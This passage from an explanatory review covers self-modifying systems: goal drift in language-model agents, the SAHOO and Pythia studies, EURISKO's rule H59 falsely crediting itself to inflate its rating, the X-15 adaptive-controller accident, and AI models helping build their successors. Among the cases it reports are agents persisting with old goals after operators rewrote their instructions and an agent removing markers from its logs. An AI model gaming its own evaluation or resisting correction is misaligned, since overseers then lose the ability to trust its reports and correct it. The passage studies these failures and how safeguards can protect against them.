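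Some of this drift is closer to a failure to undo earlier decisions than to a change of goal. In a related test, most models invested new money in the right companies but didn't sell the wrong holdings they had inherited. In the main test, a clearer instruction to use the entire budget, including existing investments, corrected GPT-5-mini's behavior.

An agent's history can also make it keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If an agent carries its memory from version to version, this effect would make its operators' corrections less effective. Results in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment. All these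 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Limits on drift

If each version only has to resemble the one before it, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a gate rejects any change of more than 0.1 on some scale of behaviour. Ten changes of 0.05 would all pass, and together they could move the agent by 0.5. A limit of 0.44 measured from the first version would stop that series at the ninth change.

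In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a system that stops a model's self-improvement when a "Goal Drift Index" exceeds 0.44. The index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of the model's outputs, with the largest weight, 0.38, on meaning. The system also stops when the output breaks all its constraints, or when the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high. The team ran Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks.

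| Domain | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift stayed below the limit everywhere, including on the truthfulness tasks, where 91 of the violations were fabrications. The drift index measures how much the output has changed, not whether the change is bad. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one also changes the meaning, while a fluent falsehood may change little besides the facts. The separate constraint checks gave a more useful warning here.

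These results compare the start and end of runs with the safeguards active, so they don't measure how much harm the safeguards prevented. The weights and limits also came from only 54 calibration observations. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%; its count of 173 out of 189 supports the higher figure. Sahoo and colleagues have shown that drift can be tracked alongside quality, but they haven't yet shown that their limit keeps an agent's goal from changing.

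### Going back to an earlier version

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) compared steering an unstable agent with letting it run and choosing a version afterwards. The study, at Massachusetts General Hospital, used a system called Pythia to find symptoms in doctors' notes. A frozen language model, Llama 3.1 70B, classifies each note, and other agents running on the same model explain its errors and rewrite its prompt. They make the prompt more inclusive if it misses too many real cases and stricter if it raises too many false alarms.

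This correction can overshoot, like the step size of the one-number learner. The researchers ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms, using 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation. For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID that appeared in 3% of notes, the share of real cases detected swung between 100% and zero. In two rounds the prompt detected no cases, yet its accuracy was at least 95% because almost every note was negative.

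F1 is a better measure. It combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives F1 on the validation notes.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | Best result with a guiding agent | Version chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
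| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The paper states that instability was worse for rarer symptoms. Brain fog was the worst case, but the score fell more for shortness of breath than for chest pain, so the pattern isn't consistent across all three.

The guiding agent monitored the results and directed the system to try another approach whenever they failed to improve. This reduced the swings on the development notes, where F1 for brain fog reached 0.47, but F1 was zero on the validation notes because the prompt had adapted to details of the development notes. The other remedy, a selector agent, avoided the collapse by letting all seven rounds finish and then picking the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes.

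In the Pythia experiment, the selector chose the first round for all three symptoms, so stopping there, without the six later rounds, would have given the same final result. This supports a narrower conclusion than the research group's popular account, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which recommends letting a chaotic process run and then picking the best outcome. The study also tested only one kind of guidance. Pythia's design includes a rollback to the previous prompt when F1 falls, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it was active in the unstable runs, so those runs can't show whether a one-step rollback is enough.

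Choosing a prompt afterwards also depends on having good enough data to choose with. For brain fog, the selector chose a prompt that scored 0.25 on the validation notes, while the second round's prompt scored 0.44. Only 3% of the 200 notes used to make the choice were positive, or about six cases, so missing one changes the detection rate by about 17 points. Cagan and colleagues could identify the better prompt only by looking at the validation notes, and if they had used those to choose, they would have had no notes left to test the choice on.

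## Records of running systems, from EURISKO to AI laboratories in 2026

Since at least the 1960s, engineers have run systems that adjust themselves, usually to get some other job done. Records of these systems can show that a failure happens outside controlled experiments, but not how often, because people mostly write up the remarkable cases. The records also rarely establish what caused a failure, because nobody reran the same events with one part changed.

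### A program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University created EURISKO, the program that Schmidhuber drew on for his thesis, in response to the decline of his earlier program, AM. AM combined about a hundred concepts from set theory into new ones, guided by some 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as AM went on. By then AM had moved from sets to arithmetic and number theory, where its rules gave little guidance. Lenat was already working on EURISKO by 1976, and its rules were supposed to change along with the subject.

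*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores every concept as a "unit", a kind of form with named slots. One slot, Worth, holds a rating from 0 to 1,000. When the program designed fleets for a space war game, the unit for energy guns started with a Worth of 500. The rating fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make these guns harmless.

In EURISKO, a heuristic is also a unit, with slots for its conditions and actions and a rating of its own. Any heuristic that works on units can therefore work on other heuristics, or on itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a heuristic for things that are sometimes useful but sometimes just take up a lot of time, which recommended looking for more specialised versions of them. The heuristic itself fitted that description, so EURISKO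 applied it to itself. One useful result was a heuristic that recommended extreme specialisations of things that usually waste time.

EURISKO could also learn from a bad edit. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, which triggered another rule for making it more general. EURISKO changed an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The new version tested as potentially relevant much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. Most of these were too broad, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. Two survived, one in altered form.

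For years, when Lenat let heuristics modify heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. The conditions or actions of a single rule could fill more than a page of code, and a small blind change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat then spread the same information over dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and many small changes produced valid rules. EURISKO's ability to improve its rules therefore depended heavily on how people had written them, although it later proposed new kinds of slot itself.

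Lenat also stored EURISKO's control loop as units so that the program could improve it, but every such change caused bugs. EURISKO learned that one of its programming language's equality tests was a faster, stricter version of another, and tried substituting it throughout its own code. Most of the substitutions introduced bugs, but an occasional one was an improvement. Testing a rule also took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the rule's value.

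### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see what made it so valuable. When they monitored it, they found that whenever another part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat gives no formula for the ratings, but a simple one shows why this would raise a rule's rating. Suppose a rule's rating is the average worth of everything that lists it as a discoverer. A rule that has produced two concepts worth 900 and eight worth 200 gets a rating of 340. A rule that produces no concepts, but adds its name to the two worth 900, gets a rating of 900. If EURISKO keeps and favours highly rated rules, it will keep and favour rules that inflate their own ratings, even if no part of the program is designed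 to cheat.

EURISKO did well at the war game because it was good at finding loopholes in the rules, and the same kind of search can exploit a poorly protected rating. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The trick was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally created what he called a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This is an early case of a designer locking part of the meta-level after a self-modifying system had corrupted its own evaluation. The protection also has to cover the data used in the evaluation, since H59 could falsify the records that the rating code read without altering the code itself.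 The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent did much the same four decades later when it removed the markers from its logs.

EURISKO also produced a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this rule was one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, so the eliminations stopped. Johnson describes other rules that did little except trigger themselves again, trapping the program in an endless loop.

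EURISKO's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. About every 12 hours of computing time, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked, so the program's successes don't show that it could run safely by itself. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts, 11 of them valuable new heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject.

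Nearly everything known about H59 comes from Lenat himself. Johnson's account draws on interviews with him, and Lenat's papers leave out most of the technical detail. According to the web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, enthusiasts found the code in November 2023 in a Stanford archive, where a password had protected it until Lenat's death. One of them has since run it. Researchers could now check how the ratings worked. But H59 appeared in a run that Lenat was steering, so a new run that didn't produce it would be only weak evidence against his account.

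### An aircraft that tuned its own controls

A controller that adjusts its own strength can also go wrong, and physical systems leave better records. Suppose an aircraft points x degrees away from where it should. At each clock tick, the controller applies a correction of k times x, where k is the gain. If the correction takes effect immediately, each tick multiplies x by 1 − k. The gain plays the same role as the step size in the one-number learner, and x shrinks toward zero for any gain between 0 and 2.

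If the control surfaces respond one tick late, each correction is based on the previous error, and the aircraft is stable only for gains between 0 and 1. In the table, both versions start with an error of 1, and the late version also has an error of 1 at the next tick.

| Gain | Error with immediate response | Error with response one tick late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 |
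| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.625 |

In a real aircraft, an oscillation like the one in the last row can't grow forever, because the surfaces can move only so far and so fast. It can settle into a steady swing between those limits, called a limit cycle.

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. It had to work in both dense and extremely thin air, where the same movement of a control surface has very different effects. Two of the three aircraft used gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe the method in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008):

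1. A filter picks out the part of the controller's output that oscillates at frequencies where instability would first appear.
2. The controller compares the size of this oscillation with a fixed threshold.
3. If the oscillation is above the threshold, the gain falls. If it is below, the gain rises.

The controller kept the gain as high as it could without losing stability, because a high gain gave the best performance. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry. The drawback is that the method deliberately operates close to the limit of stability. In the example, let k be the controller's gain multiplied by the effect of the surfaces. If that effect is 0.1 in thin air, a gain of 8 makes k equal to 0.8, which is stable. If the aircraft then falls into denser air where the effect is 0.5, k rises to 4 unless the controller cuts its gain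 to below 2 in time.

### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident in which a crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

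| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system, and continues until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it goes too far and starts a slow sideways drift |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
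| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, driving the surfaces to their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and its design let a controller fault interfere with the pilot's control. But the limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, which came from equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions.

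People could have stopped the sequence at several points. Within a minute of launch, the data reaching the ground became erratic, and Adams later reported warning lights and the loss of two of the systems that damped the aircraft's motion. But ground control kept telling him he was looking good. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took direct control, as he was supposed to. His workload was extremely high, and he probably confused the two display modes of his main instrument.

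The causes of the X-15 accident are still partly a matter of judgement, even with flight data and several investigations. The original accident board suggested that Adams was prone to a type of disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected his decisions.

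Dydek and colleagues instead simulated the flight. They had no recorded data from the crash, so they represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, while the gains went into a limit cycle. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. It shows that a single sudden fault can make a controller of this kind fail, but not that this fault occurred in the real flight.

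Their redesigned controller recovered from the same simulated fault. One improvement is in how it learns when a control surface reaches its limit. If the controller commands 40 degrees and the surface stops at 30, the missing 10 degrees cause some of the remaining error, and that part isn't evidence that the gains are wrong. The new controller calculates that part and adjusts its gains only in response to the rest. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. A simulation of one assumed fault can't support such a broad claim, and the stability proof covers only aircraft that fit its assumptions.

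### Proofs that left out part of the machine

By around 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how complex the controlled system was and that nothing disturbed it. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). They took a simple system that the standard model described well for slow commands and added a fast response that the model ignored. The adaptive controllers could then become unstable if a rapidly varying command excited the ignored response, or if a small persistent disturbance slowly pushed the gain too high.

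The late-responding aircraft illustrates the second way. Suppose the controller treats any error as a sign that its gain is too low, and at each tick raises the gain by a tenth of the square of the measured error. If its measurements are perfect and it starts with a low gain and a small error, the error dies away and the gain stops rising. But if the sensor has random noise with a typical size of 0.1, the measured error never dies away, and the gain rises by at least 0.001 per tick on average. Starting from 0.5, the gain passes 1 within about 500 ticks, and for most of that time the aircraft seems to fly well. The aircraft then starts to oscillate more and more widely, and the larger errors make the controller raise the gain even faster.

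Engineers have several remedies, each with a different guarantee.

A **dead zone** stops the adjustment whenever the measured error is below a threshold, for example 0.3. If the designer sets the threshold above any error that noise can cause, noise no longer changes the gain. However, the controller also no longer adjusts the gain to remove errors below the threshold, and a disturbance larger than the designer expected can restart the drift.

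**Leakage** pulls the gain back towards zero, or another safe value, at every tick. If the controller loses 0.5% of its gain per tick, the drift from 0.5 reverses and the gain settles at about 0.23. Harrison and colleagues used weight decay, which works similarly, when training STAR. Leakage prevents slow drift without requiring an exact limit on the noise, but it also reduces a correct gain during a calm flight, which weakens the response to the next gust. In this example, a disturbance that pushed the gain above about 0.83 would still start a runaway, because the oscillation would raise the gain faster than leakage reduced it.

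**Bounded parameters** are the simplest remedy. If the designer caps the gain at 0.8, it can't go higher, regardless of noise. The cap keeps the aircraft stable only if every permitted gain is safe on the real machine and the gain changes slowly enough. If the control surfaces actually respond two ticks late, the stability limit falls to about 0.62, so a cap of 0.8 is too high.

**Sufficiently varied input** helps controllers that estimate several quantities at once. Suppose the aircraft's response is a × command + b, where a is the strength of the controls and b is a steady push from the wind. If the command is always 2 and the response is 6, then a = 3, b = 0 and a = 1, b = 4 fit equally well, and noise can move the controller's estimates from one pair to the other. A command of 5 would separate them, because the first pair would give a response of 15 and the second a response of 9. In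 the ideal case, varied commands make the estimates converge on the true values, and small disturbances then cause only small errors. But the commands have to vary slowly enough not to excite the responses that the model leaves out, which was the first of the two failures that Rohrs and colleagues found.

Adaptive controllers are only partly comparable to self-modifying learners. A controller changes its gains, but not the rule that changes them, and it can't edit its target or the remedies above. The X-15 and Rohrs's examples are therefore cases where the adjustments diverge although the rule for making them is fixed. They give no evidence about whether a system would keep its goals, though EURISKO's record gives a little.

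### Models that help to build their successors

By 2026, AI laboratories were using language models to help build newer ones. If a model helps write the code or run the experiments that produce its successor, its flaws can affect the successor even if the first model has no access to its own weights.

We can't tell from a laboratory's record of progress how much its models contributed, because there is no identical laboratory that worked without them for comparison. If newer models improve faster, more automated research could explain part of the gain, but so could better ideas from people or more computing power.

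H59 suggests that a flaw could do the most harm in the tests a model helps to write for its successor, or in the records it keeps that people use to judge that successor. An error there can make a worse successor look better. Those tests and records need protection from the model, as EURISKO's ratings needed protection from its rules.

A laboratory could also wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would involve people again at the point where one generation starts to shape another. If the laboratory produced such a model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of each cycle. Evaluators could use that time to run the longer tests that Moser and colleagues recommend, although they would still miss any damage that the tests don't measure.
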